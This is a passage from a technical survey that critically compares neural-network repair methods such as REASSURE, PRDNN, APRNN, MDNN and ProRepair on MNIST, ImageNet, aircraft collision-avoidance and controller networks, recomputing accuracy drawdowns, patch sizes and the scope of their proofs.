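The theorem on side effects covers only the specification used in the repair. Suppose the patch makes the network classify a region of images as "7", and before the repair the network correctly classified the images in a neighboring region as "1". The specification does not cover the ones, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will still be classified correctly. Because the repaired network is continuous, the score for "7" remains high just across the boundary, and some ones there may be misclassified as sevens.

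The patch is minimal only in its largest change, which is a narrow measure of harm. In the example, only about 30% of the region had outputs above 2. Capping the output at 2 would fix those points with the same largest change of 1 and leave the rest of the region unchanged. The affine patch also changes nearly all the outputs that were already correct. The theorem does not cover caps, because a capped network is not linear on the region.

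Fu and Li also claim that their method always finds a repair and that the result always satisfies the specification. Both claims hold for a single faulty input, but Tao and colleagues describe larger repair sets for which the claims fail. If inputs in one linear region have conflicting requirements, as in the three-input example in the previous section, the tool returns a faulty network without reporting the conflict. When two adjacent faulty regions have different specifications, the outputs on their shared boundary may violate both. Running the repaired network on the whole repair set is therefore worthwhile, even though the method comes with a proof.

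### Why a patch rarely helps with other images

A linear region contains infinitely many inputs, and the patch corrects all of them. Fu and Li call this automatic generalization. But in the tests on foggy digits described earlier, REASSURE's generalization gain was zero, the same as a lookup table's.

A patch helps a new image only if the image falls in a repaired region or the thin margin around it. To be in the same region as a repaired image, the new image has to turn each ReLU unit on or off just as the repaired image does. The small MNIST network in Tao and colleagues' tests has 200 hidden units. If a similar digit matched the repaired one on each unit with a probability of 95%, and the units were independent, it would match on all 200 about once in 28,500 tries. Real units are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how a region can hold infinitely many images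 and still contain almost none of the images in a test set.

Fu and Li's own results support the same conclusion. In 2021 they repaired an MNIST network that classified 98.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 test images raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. Each increase corresponds to the number of images repaired, so the net effect on the other test images was approximately zero.

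The average change in the outputs fits this explanation too. With 100 images repaired, the average L∞ difference over the 70,000 training and test images was 0.0011. If only the repaired images had changed, each by the maximum of 1, the average would have been 0.0014.

Even a tiny change to a repaired image usually moves it outside the region where the patch acts. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repaired adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause an error. They then tested ten other adversarial versions of each original image, with each pixel changed by at most 0.1. After 200 repairs to a convolutional MNIST network, the network repaired with REASSURE classified 13.0% of these versions correctly. The one repaired with PRDNN classified 73.2% correctly, with a drawdown of 2.2 points. On a small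 fully connected network, REASSURE's figure was 1.4%.

The results are different when the network has few inputs. On ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers as input, Chi and colleagues report that all the tools they compared, including REASSURE, generalized well to new violations of the same safety property. One would expect this if the violations lie in a limited number of regions, because 500 repaired examples would then reach many of those regions.

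### The size of a patch

Each patch has to store the inequalities that describe its region, and in image networks these take up more space than the correction itself. Tao and colleagues count the new parameters for one region as

(inputs + 1) × (outputs + hidden units) + 1

For the small MNIST network this is 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851. The original network has 89,610 parameters, so fixing one region nearly triples its size.

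The network grows with each further region patched. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair 500 regions of the MNIST 9 × 100 network, the parameter count rose from 150,210 to 318,075,710. Classifying one image then took a minute and used 8 GB of graphics memory. APRNN's repair of the same 500 points added no parameters.

These counts include every inequality, but many may not affect the shape of the region, and Fu and Li remove those that don't. For the HCAS aircraft network, this left an average of 3.28 inequalities out of 125, and each patch added about 66 parameters to a network of around 3,000. Patching all 87 faulty regions would add roughly 5,700 parameters, which is manageable, though more than PRDNN adds by doubling the network. Removing redundant inequalities probably saves much less in image networks. In three dimensions, a few flat boundaries can enclose a region and make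 the others irrelevant, but in 784 dimensions most boundaries can cut the region from a different direction.

### Patching features instead of pixels

A patch can cover more images if it starts at a later layer. Fu and Li split the network into an early part, which turns the image into a list of features, and a late part, which classifies the features. They then patch a linear region of the late part. The patch affects every image whose features fall in that region, so it could help with faulty images that look quite different but have similar features.

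For the same reason, the locality guarantee no longer applies to images, only to features. The early layers may map a photograph whose classification was repaired and an unrelated, correctly classified one to the same feature region.

Fu and Li tested this on AlexNet, cut to ten classes, with faulty photographs from ImageNet-A. The patch started at the third-to-last hidden layer. The original network's accuracy was 83.1%, which gives these drawdowns in percentage points:

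| Photographs repaired | REASSURE, feature space | PRDNN, last layer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |

On the largest repair set, the patches did much less damage than PRDNN or fine-tuning. Retraining did less damage than patching on the repair sets of 20 and 50 photographs, but it needs the original training data, and it fixed only 96% of the largest repair set. The comparison may be unfair to PRDNN, because Fu and Li report only its last-layer repair here, and PRDNN's drawdown depends heavily on which layer is repaired.

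For 20 photographs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points even though the outputs changed by only 0.0012 on average. As with the HCAS repair described earlier, the small change in the outputs was a poor measure of the damage. Fu and Li nevertheless describe the patches as preserving the network's performance.

Starting later in the network also makes the patches smaller. In this experiment they added about 500,000 parameters on average, 0.1% of what patches at the input layer would have needed. The experiment had no generalization set, so it is still unknown whether these patches also generalize better. Fu and Li left a closer study of feature-space repair to later work.

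### Assigning patches to other inputs

Chi and colleagues widen patches with a tool first called AdvRepair and later PatchPro. It repairs a whole box around each original image instead of a single linear region. The box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a chosen radius, so it can span many linear regions.

Each box gets its own small patch network, which the tool trains using a verifier. For each wrong class, the verifier computes an upper limit on how far that class could outscore the correct one anywhere in the box, and training lowers these limits. Once they are all below zero, the verifier has proven the repair for the whole box. If training stalls, the tool splits the box and continues with the parts. A separate indicator checks whether an input lies in one of the boxes and switches on the matching patch. A patch is either fully on or fully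 off, so the output can jump at the edge of a box.

On the convolutional MNIST network with 200 repairs and a radius of 0.1, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, found no errors in any of AdvRepair's boxes, but found an error in every box around an image that REASSURE had repaired. A lookup function like the one described earlier would also have passed this test, since the indicator identifies inputs inside the box, so the patches are useful only if they help with images outside the boxes.

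For those images, the tool chooses patches by a rule of thumb. It considers only patches trained for the label that the original network gives the new image. It picks the ten whose original images produced outputs most similar to the new image's, then adds those patches' outputs to the network's own.

With this rule and nearly every repair set, the repaired VGG19 reportedly resisted attacks on 93.4% of new CIFAR-10 test images (small color photographs in ten classes), and the repaired ResNet18 resisted attacks on 88.3%. Drawdown was zero in all these tests.

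These figures don't show that the repair would stop a real attack. In the experiment, the tool chose the patches using the clean image and kept them when the attack altered the image. A deployed network would receive only the altered image. If the attack had already fooled the original network, the rule would select patches for the wrong label and could reinforce the mistake. Chi and colleagues suggest that a separate detector could recover the correct label first, but the reported defense does not depend on one because it fixes the patches before the attack.

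The results suggest that the repair's success comes mostly from using the clean image's label. Doubling the attack radius left both percentages unchanged, and Chi and colleagues note that both match the networks' ordinary accuracy. A system that recorded the label of each clean image and repeated it for the attacked version would do equally well. Zero drawdown is also unsurprising, since the patches support the label that the network already gives.

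For these larger networks, Chi and colleagues trained the patches in feature space, which also means the proof no longer applies. They estimated the range of features in a box by sampling images from it, so other images in the box may have features outside that range.

### Repairing global robustness

Some faults concern the whole input space, so a patch on one region cannot fix them. One example is a violation of global robustness. A network is globally robust if a small change to any input in a large set changes the output by no more than ε. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group as REASSURE, repairs these violations by changing the weights of the last layer instead of adding a patch.

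REGLO uses the fact that two nearby inputs can have very different outputs only if the network is steep somewhere between them. The slope of a ReLU network is constant within a linear region, so the tool can search for regions whose slope exceeds a limit. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer that brings all of these regions within the limit. Because this change may make other regions steeper, the tool repeats the search until it finds no violations.

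The guarantee outside the repaired regions is much weaker than REASSURE's. After one round of repair, outputs there may differ by up to

ε + 2L‖Δθ‖‖X‖

where L limits how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. If L is large, this limit can be far above ε. REGLO always has a solution in each round, but only because setting all the last-layer weights to zero would satisfy the constraints. Such a network gives the same answer to everyone, so the existence of a repair guarantees nothing about accuracy.

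The loss of accuracy varied widely. On a German credit dataset, the repair had to ensure that changing only an applicant's age changed the output by at most 0.01. Repairing for all ages lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%, while repairing only for ages 25 to 54 lowered it to 69.3%. Fu and colleagues mention a drop of only 0.9 points in their summary of these results. On traffic signs, repairs for three classes lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 97.4%, 90.9% and 96.0%.

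These repairs did not establish the required robustness either. Searching for every steep region takes too much computation on larger networks, so in these experiments the tool repaired 30 areas chosen by random sampling. In the credit repair for all ages, the verifier could only prove that the output changes by at most 0.29, and an attack found a pair of inputs whose outputs differed by 0.028. Both values exceed the required 0.01, although the reported share of violating pairs rounds to 0.0%. REGLO did satisfy the stated property on three security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, taking between 3 seconds and about 9 minutes.

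## Smallest weight changes, fine-tuning and retraining

MDNN, which Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, changes existing weights instead of adding a patch. A verifier normally searches for an input that makes a fixed network violate a requirement. MDNN instead fixes the input and uses the verifier to find the smallest weight change that makes the network satisfy the requirement.

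### Turning a repair into a verification problem

Their example is a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. For the input (3, 4) the hidden units give 0 and 2 and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network chooses class 2. The repair should make it choose class 1. If the repair adds w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ to the weights of the first layer, the hidden units become

- h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)
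- h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

The first output is h₁ − h₂ and the second is h₂ − h₁. Because the input is fixed, these are the equations of a small ReLU network whose inputs are the four weight changes. An ordinary verifier can therefore check whether any changes between −δ and δ make the first output at least as high as the second, and return them if they exist. MDNN repeats this query in a binary search for the smallest δ that works.

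In this example the smallest δ, worked out by hand, is 2/7, or about 0.29. Lowering w₂ and w₄ by that amount switches h₂ off. Both outputs are then zero, and the tie technically satisfies the requirement. If class 1's output has to exceed the other output by 0.1, the margin Refaeli and Katz use in their example, the smallest δ rises to 0.72, about two and a half times as large, because h₁ now has to switch on.

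MDNN changes the weights of only one layer, for the same reason as APRNN. When there are several faulty inputs, it makes a copy of the network for each and solves them all at once. Verification is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Fu and Li put the practical limit at a few hundred units.

MDNN can also repair a network so that a property holds at infinitely many inputs. It corrects a list of known violations, verifies the result, adds any new violation to the list and starts again. If this loop ends, the final change is the smallest one to that layer that satisfies the property, because any change that satisfies the property everywhere also corrects the listed inputs and so cannot be smaller than the smallest change that corrects them.

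### Removing watermarks

Goldberger and colleagues applied MDNN to watermarks, which are secret inputs that a vendor trains a network to label in an unexpected way. If a copy of the network gives the same odd labels, the vendor can claim ownership. A good watermark is hard to remove, and the researchers measured this difficulty by how much the weights must change to remove it.

We cannot tell from the size of the weight change how much accuracy a network loses when its watermarks are removed. Fu and Li measured this loss on an MNIST network with 150 hidden units and an original accuracy of 96.8%. They could not get MDNN's code to run, so they tested the repaired networks its developers had released, and they used REASSURE to remove the same watermarks from the original network.

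| Watermarks removed | Accuracy after MDNN | Accuracy after REASSURE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| 25 | 6.7% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 96.8% |

Removing a single watermark with MDNN lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. With 25 removed, accuracy fell below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, so the repair must have pushed digits away from their correct labels. One possible but untested reason is that the specification only forbids the watermark's old label. A change that lowers the score for "3" on one watermark also lowers it on real threes that activate the same units.

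MDNN's developers made these repaired networks, so the poor results cannot come from a rival misusing the tool. But they were studying how well watermarks resist removal, and the collapse is good for a vendor because a thief who removed 25 watermarks this way would be left with a useless network. REASSURE's unchanged accuracy is unsurprising because the watermarks are randomly chosen images, and a patch around one is unlikely to affect any digit.

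The test is still strong evidence against measuring harm by the size of a weight change, because MDNN is designed to make that change as small as possible.

### Smaller changes across several layers

Changing several layers together can make the total change smaller still. Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network at certain layers, proposes new values for those layers, and uses a single-layer solver to find the smallest change to each piece that produces those values. It repeats this until time runs out and keeps the smallest total change it has found, which may not be the smallest possible. Of the three search strategies they tried, a greedy one generally worked best. They report that the tool compares favorably with single-layer modification in both accuracy and the size of the change.

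Refaeli and Katz's worked example shows why a smaller weight change need not disturb a network less. The outputs for one input are 11 and −11, and the second should be higher. The smallest single-layer repair has size 2.21, and a two-layer repair has size 2.11. The two-layer repair changes one weight from 0.01 to 0 and another from −1 to 1.1. The first change moves both outputs by 10 because it removes a signal that later weights amplify. The second is 210 times as large but moves only one output, by 2.1. Refaeli and Katz prefer the two-layer repair because they expect a smaller change to disturb the network less, yet nearly all of the disturbance comes from the change of 0.01. An even smaller total change would therefore not have guaranteed a better result in the watermark test.

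### Why fine-tuning on failures forgets

Fine-tuning puts no limit on the weight change. It lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, on the faulty inputs. For a small gradient step of size η on a faulty input b, the loss L on another input a changes by approximately

−η ∇L(a) · ∇L(b)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps a as well. If they point in opposite directions, it makes the loss on a worse. In ordinary training, a would sooner or later appear in a batch and its own gradient would correct the damage. When the training data consist only of failures, nothing corrects it.

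A classifier with two weights can show the effect. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights 1 and −0.5, and answers "yes" when the result is positive. The input a = (1, 1) scores 0.5, which is correctly "yes", and b = (1, 0) scores 1 but should be "no". Since b's second number is zero, training on b alone lowers w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. The answer for a becomes wrong when w₁ reaches 0.5, but the answer for b stays wrong until w₁ reaches 0. The weights −0.1 and 0.2 would classify both correctly, but finding them requires raising w₂, which training does only if it includes a.

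Early stopping cannot solve this problem. If training stops while w₁ is above 0.5, a stays correct and b stays wrong. If it stops between 0 and 0.5, both are wrong. A penalty on the size of the weight change has the same effect, since it only determines how far w₁ falls. Real networks have many more weights, so the conflict is rarely this complete, but the loss of efficacy is still large. The cautious fine-tuning described earlier, which combined both precautions, left most of the adversarial photographs in its repair set wrong. Layer-LP repair avoids this loss because it treats correctness as a constraint.

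The original data supplies the missing gradients, but a small sample may not be enough. Ma and colleagues tested SEAM, which tries to make a network unlearn a backdoor, and I-REPAIR, which locates suspicious weights and fine-tunes them. Each method received 1% of the training data as clean examples, along with 50 images containing a backdoor trigger. Across 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, SEAM fixed between 12% and 98% of the images with the trigger, while I-REPAIR fixed all 50 in one case and none in five. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, 1% of the training data is only five images per class, and SEAM cut the accuracy of a ResNet18 network from about 76% to about 8%. SEAM generally improved with more clean data, up to the 5% that the researchers tried.

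### Four methods on the same MNIST failures

Fu and Li compared REASSURE, retraining, fine-tuning and PRDNN on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They repaired the network on 10, 20, 50 and 100 of the images it had misclassified, and every method fixed all of them. Retraining used the full training data.

The faulty images came from the same test set that Fu and Li used to measure accuracy, and the repaired images account for all of REASSURE's rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%.

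PRDNN's measured drawdown of 1.9 points understates the damage, because the repaired images are also in the test set. After 100 repairs its accuracy was 96.1%, or 9,610 correct answers. Of these, 100 are the repaired images, so it classified 9,510 of the other 9,900 correctly. The original network classified 9,800 of those correctly, so the loss on them is 290 images, or 2.9 points.

The table gives the published accuracy, followed by the drawdown on the unrepaired test images, calculated in the same way. The published accuracies have only one decimal place, so each drawdown could be off by about 0.1 points.

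| Images repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% / 0.0 | 98.1% / 0.0 | 97.6% / 0.5 | 97.8% / 0.3 |
| 20 | 98.2% / 0.0 | 98.4% / −0.2 | 78.6% / 19.6 | 97.1% / 1.1 |
| 50 | 98.5% / 0.0 | 98.7% / −0.2 | 67.0% / 31.7 | 96.7% / 1.8 |
| 100 | 99.0% / 0.0 | 99.0% / 0.0 | 81.9% / 17.3 | 96.1% / 2.9 |

Retraining matched or slightly exceeded REASSURE's accuracy without adding any parameters. After 100 repairs, the retrained network's outputs had changed by an average of 0.0084 over all 70,000 training and test images. The repaired images can account for at most 0.0014 of that, so retraining also changed the outputs on many other images. Some of these may have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, with little net effect on accuracy, but the published figures do not include the counts.

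Fine-tuning did very badly with 20 or more images, but its results are erratic. It lost 31.7 points with 50 images and 17.3 with 100, although one would expect more repairs to do more damage. Fu and Li used a learning rate of 0.01 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.001 for retraining. They also used momentum of 0.9, which adds up successive steps and can make them up to ten times larger when they point the same way. A lower learning rate removed most of fine-tuning's drawdown in the fog-line experiment, so gentler settings might have done much better here too. The drawdown in the table is therefore probably larger than careful fine-tuning would cause.

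Fu and Li also sampled points close to the repaired images. With 100 repairs, the outputs at these points changed by an average of 0.25 for REASSURE, 0.51 for PRDNN, 0.80 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for retraining, out of a maximum of 1. Correcting a confident mistake requires a change close to 1, so REASSURE's low figure may mean that it left many neighboring points misclassified.

### Moving features into a safe box

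ProRepair also trains on the faulty inputs alone. Ma and colleagues divide the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into scores. ProRepair keeps the late layers fixed and searches for features that they would score correctly. It then trains the early layers to produce those features, rather than training toward the correct label.

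Computing the full set of such features is intractable, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it. It starts with a box centered on the faulty input's current features. For each other class, a verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead that holds throughout the box. If all the bounds are at least zero, the box is safe. Otherwise, the tool moves the center to the corner of the box that looks most promising and tries again.

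Suppose there are two features and the correct class leads by the first minus the second. A faulty input has the features (0.2, 0.5), so the correct class trails by 0.3. With a box that extends 0.1 in each direction, the search proceeds as follows:

| Center of the box | Lead at the center | Lowest lead in the box |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
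| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The search stops at the fourth box. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to move the input's features toward the box's center, (0.5, 0.2). Once they are within 0.1 of it, the answer is certain to be correct. ProRepair aims for the center rather than the nearest edge because the distance to the edge shrinks to zero as the features approach the box, so training could stall just outside.

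To repair a whole region, ProRepair first searches it for the input that seems to violate the specification most. If this input is faulty, ProRepair repairs it as a single point and then uses the verifier to try to prove the whole region correct. If the proof fails, the tool cuts the region in half and repeats the process on each half. It cuts along an input dimension that has both a wide range and a strong influence on the output. In the aircraft tests, this combined rule took 150 steps on average, compared with 358 when choosing by width alone. The tool stops if the number of parts exceeds 10,000.

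ProRepair's proof covers only the repair set. Training also moves the features of other inputs, and nothing in the loss keeps them where they were, so the explanation of forgetting above applies here too. Ma and colleagues nevertheless report an average drawdown of under 2 points on both corrupted and backdoored images. The box does not seem to be the reason, because when they replaced it with a single target point found by gradient descent, accuracy stayed high and only generalization got worse.

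### Do late layers cause the damage?

Ma and colleagues attribute ProRepair's low drawdown to leaving the late layers unchanged. They argue that PRDNN and APRNN have to fit every correction into the last few layers, and that the large changes this requires alter how the network maps features to classes. In one backdoor repair, APRNN left the features unchanged but lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while ProRepair lost 1.5.

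That seems to contradict the SqueezeNet experiment, where late layers were much safer to repair than early ones. Other results support Ma and colleagues. On the MNIST fog lines, repairing the last layer did more damage than repairing the one before it. Except where they noted otherwise, Fu and Li found that PRDNN worked best on the first hidden layer. After they repaired all 87 faulty regions of the HCAS network, accuracy was 85.6% when they repaired the first layer and only 70.5% when they repaired the last. The last layer has more weights than the first (125 against 75), so a shortage of weights cannot explain the difference.

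These experiments all used PRDNN, which changes one layer and never switches a unit on or off. ProRepair changes many layers in small steps, and units can switch freely. Comparing ProRepair with APRNN therefore does not separate the effect of the choice of layer from the effect of the method. The ablation study varies the box search, the size of the box and the rule for splitting regions, but does not apply the same training to the late layers. In other networks, last-layer fine-tuning ruined ResNet152 but barely affected two vision transformers.

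The type of fault may matter more than the position of the layer. In a backdoored network, the early layers give an image with the trigger nearly the same features as a genuine image of the attacker's chosen class. A late repair cannot separate the two, so the early layers have to change. If the features of the faulty inputs are already distinct and the network scores them badly, a late repair should be enough, and it does not change the features of other inputs. This would explain the backdoor result and the success of last-layer repair on vision transformers, but it has not been tested directly. An engineer can check which case applies by comparing the features of the faulty inputs with those of correctly classified ones.

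### Local repair and retraining in controllers

Retraining a controller may also require a new safety proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a new obstacle appears in the surroundings of a controller already proven safe.

The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. From any safe state, B at the next state must be at most λ times its current value, where λ is between 0 and 1. B therefore starts at or below zero and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In this study, a neural network computes B.

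Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box they try three remedies in turn:

1. They keep all but the last layer of an existing certificate network and find new last-layer weights by linear programming, as in layer-LP repair. They check a grid of states with a margin wide enough to cover the gaps between them.
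2. If the linear program has no solution, they adjust the controller by gradient descent to reduce the remaining violations.
3. If that runs out of time, they retrain the controller and the certificate, but only for the box.

A final check confirms that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

They tested this on four simulated control problems with five new obstacles each. The table shows some of the running times in seconds. Retraining had a limit of 7,200 seconds.

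| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | did not finish | 932 | 86 |

Full retraining never finished in time for the second obstacle or any later one. Lv and colleagues report that local repair is on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining when retraining succeeds, but that average comes from only three runs, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5.

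The low ratio is for Mountain Car, where the first two remedies failed and the tool had to retrain inside the box, as it did on Pendulum. Linear programming then handled the later obstacles on both problems, but only when it started from a certificate made for an earlier box. When it started from the original certificate, it failed on all three obstacles for which Lv and colleagues give results. So on these two harder problems, much of the saving came from restricting the work to a small box, and none came from reusing the original certificate.

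The size of the box also affects whether linear programming is enough. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, it was enough at the default size and with a margin 20% narrower. With a margin 40% narrower, the method found no solution within the time limit. A margin 40% wider required local retraining, which took 403 and 863 seconds respectively. The researchers suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

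After five obstacles were added, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the controller has to steer around obstacles that were not there before, so it is not comparable to a drawdown in accuracy. The controller's outputs are unchanged outside the boxes, but a detour can still bring the system to states it would not otherwise have visited. The method is limited to systems with few state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

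## Repairing whole regions in aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu networks take only five numbers as input, so a repair tool may be able to prove that a safety rule holds for every encounter the rule covers. Such a proof is infeasible for networks that take photographs, which have thousands of inputs. The proofs for published repairs of one ACAS Xu network, N₂,₉, range from one covering ten flat slices of the input space to one covering every input to which five safety rules apply.

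### From corners to a whole region

A region proof has to cover infinitely many inputs with finitely many checks. Suppose the network is linear on a polytope with corners v₁, …, vₖ. Every input x in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

A linear function turns this into the same weighted average of the outputs:

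N(x) = λ₁N(v₁) + … + λₖN(vₖ)

If the outputs at all the corners satisfy an inequality a·y ≤ b, then the output at x does too, because an average of numbers that are at most b is also at most b. Checking the corners therefore proves the inequality for the whole polytope.

This works only if the network is linear on the polytope, so PRDNN cuts the specified region along the boundaries between linear regions, and APRNN moves those boundaries outside the specified region. The allowed outputs must also form a convex set, meaning any average of allowed outputs is also allowed.

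One of the rules that N₂,₉ violates does not meet this last condition. The network handles encounters in which the previous advisory was "weak left", and the rule, known as Property 8, permits either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". Suppose the network gives these scores at two corners of a linear region, where the lowest score wins:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
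| First corner | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second corner | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Both corners obey the rule, but halfway between them the network advises "strong left", which the rule forbids.

Sotoudeh and Thakur dealt with this by making the rule stricter. At each corner, they required whichever of the two permitted advisories the original network ranked higher there, which gives ordinary linear inequalities. But they describe making this choice separately at each corner, and the table shows what can go wrong if two corners of the same piece receive different advisories. The proof extends to the inside of a piece only if all its corners share one advisory, or if the tool also cuts the piece where the ranking changes. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by requiring a single advisory throughout each repaired box.

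### How many dimensions a proof can cover

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. By the earlier rough estimate of mⁿ linear regions, a plane through its input space crosses on the order of 90,000 regions, and a five-dimensional box contains over two trillion. PRDNN has to list these regions, so it is limited to two dimensions on networks of this size.

APRNN does not list linear regions, but it needs every corner of the region it repairs, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. A box over the five inputs of ACAS Xu has 32. A box in which 16 pixels of a digit image vary has 65,536, and Tao and colleagues needed 13,193 seconds for such a repair. If all 784 pixels vary, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many for any computer to list.

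A verifier can avoid checking the corners by computing, for each requirement, a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the network's true margin of safety in the box. This function is lowest where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, so finding the minimum for 784 inputs takes 784 simple choices. If the minimum is at least zero, the requirement holds everywhere in the box.

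However, the linear function may be far below the true margin. When the sum z entering a ReLU unit can lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier bounds the unit's output from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). For sums between −1 and 3, this line equals 0.75 at z = 0, where the unit outputs 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer and can make the proof fail even when the network is correct. Splitting the box narrows the range of each sum, so ProRepair splits regions that it fails to verify.

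Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, although each pixel could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the amount in the 16-pixel tests. On small color photographs, it succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 varying inputs and in 41 of 50 with 160. Success depended heavily on the verifier, and when they substituted a cruder one, ProRepair failed in all 50 attempts with 160 inputs.

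The two groups report very different drawdowns for APRNN in such repairs. Tao and colleagues report less than 0.5 points in every test with up to 16 varying pixels. Ma and colleagues tested the same kind of MNIST network with pixel changes of the same size. They report a drawdown of up to 20.13 points with 16 varying pixels, and APRNN failed in 2 of 20 attempts. Tao's group repaired five foggy digits, while Ma's group repaired randomly chosen training images that the network misclassified. The groups also chose their own settings for APRNN. Either difference could explain the gap, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a new repair.

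When a proof cannot cover the whole input space, a tool can still prove a property around chosen samples. ProF, a fairness repair tool by Ma, Xuan and colleagues, guarantees fair treatment around the samples it is given. Fairness for everyone else has to be tested, so the generalization of up to 95.93% mentioned earlier comes from testing and is not guaranteed.

### Ten slices of a five-dimensional space

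In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired N₂,₉ on ten randomly selected planes that contain violations of Property 8. They cut the planes into pieces on which the network is linear, which gave more than 150,000 corners. PRDNN found a repair of the last layer in 21.2 seconds and proved that no other layer could be repaired within its two-copy construction. MDNN had run for a few days on the same network and repaired only three points.

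The proof covers every point on the ten planes, but a two-dimensional plane has no volume in a five-dimensional space. A random encounter therefore has zero probability of lying on one of them, and the proof by itself establishes nothing about the space in between. Adding planes narrows the gaps only slowly. In a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1, spacing parallel planes 0.1 apart in the three remaining directions would take about 1,000 planes and still leave gaps between them.

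Inputs very close to a repaired plane probably do benefit. PRDNN changed only the last layer, so the repaired network is in effect an ordinary continuous one, without the jumps that repairs to earlier layers can cause. A small step away from the plane therefore changes the scores only slightly. But a repair that is as small as possible leaves some points exactly at the limit of what the rule allows, and even a tiny step from one of them may break the rule.

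Tests are needed to evaluate the repair in the rest of the space. Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 violations from 12 other random planes in that space, along with 5,466 points that the original network handled correctly. They compared PRDNN with ordinary fine-tuning and the cautious fine-tuning described earlier.

| Method | Unseen violations fixed | Safe points made unsafe | Errors on sampled repair points |
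|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, last layer | 5,176 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 5,250 | 650 | 181 |
| Cautious fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | 5,466 | at most 54 | 10 to 50 |

PRDNN fixed 94.7% of the unseen violations without breaking any of the safe points. The paper reports 95.8% generalization for fine-tuning, but it also reports 216 remaining violations, which works out to 96.0% (95.8% would leave about 230). The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

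Cautious fine-tuning fixed every unseen violation when applied to either of the last two layers, and it finished within three seconds. Applied to earlier layers, it fixed fewer than 10%. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not count it as a repair because it left errors among the points it was meant to fix. The original network had made only three errors on those points, so both forms of fine-tuning appear to have increased the number of errors there. The stricter rule may partly explain this, because it would count an error wherever a fine-tuned network switched from one permitted advisory to the other, even though the point still satisfied Property 8.

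Fine-tuning also had much poorer information in this comparison. PRDNN used the exact corners of the pieces, including those where the network was wrong. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, chosen at random on the planes, and the network was wrong at only three of these more than 150,000 points. A fairer baseline would have included the corners PRDNN used where the network was wrong.

Those three errors also show how rare the violations are. On the repaired planes, the original network broke the rule at about 0.002% of random points. A repair that makes even 0.1% of safe points unsafe could therefore create around 50 times as many violations as the original network had. Test sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe points hide this imbalance. PRDNN's clean result doesn't rule out a net increase either, because the upper limit calculated earlier for its failure rate, about 0.055%,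 is more than 25 times the original violation rate.

### Twenty-four boxes

APRNN can repair regions that have volume. Tao and colleagues used five rules that apply to N₂,₉ (Properties 1 to 4 and Property 8 from the 2017 study by Katz and colleagues). They divided the inputs covered by these rules into small five-dimensional boxes and selected 24 that contained violations. The repaired network had to satisfy the rules throughout each box and give the same advisory at every point in it.

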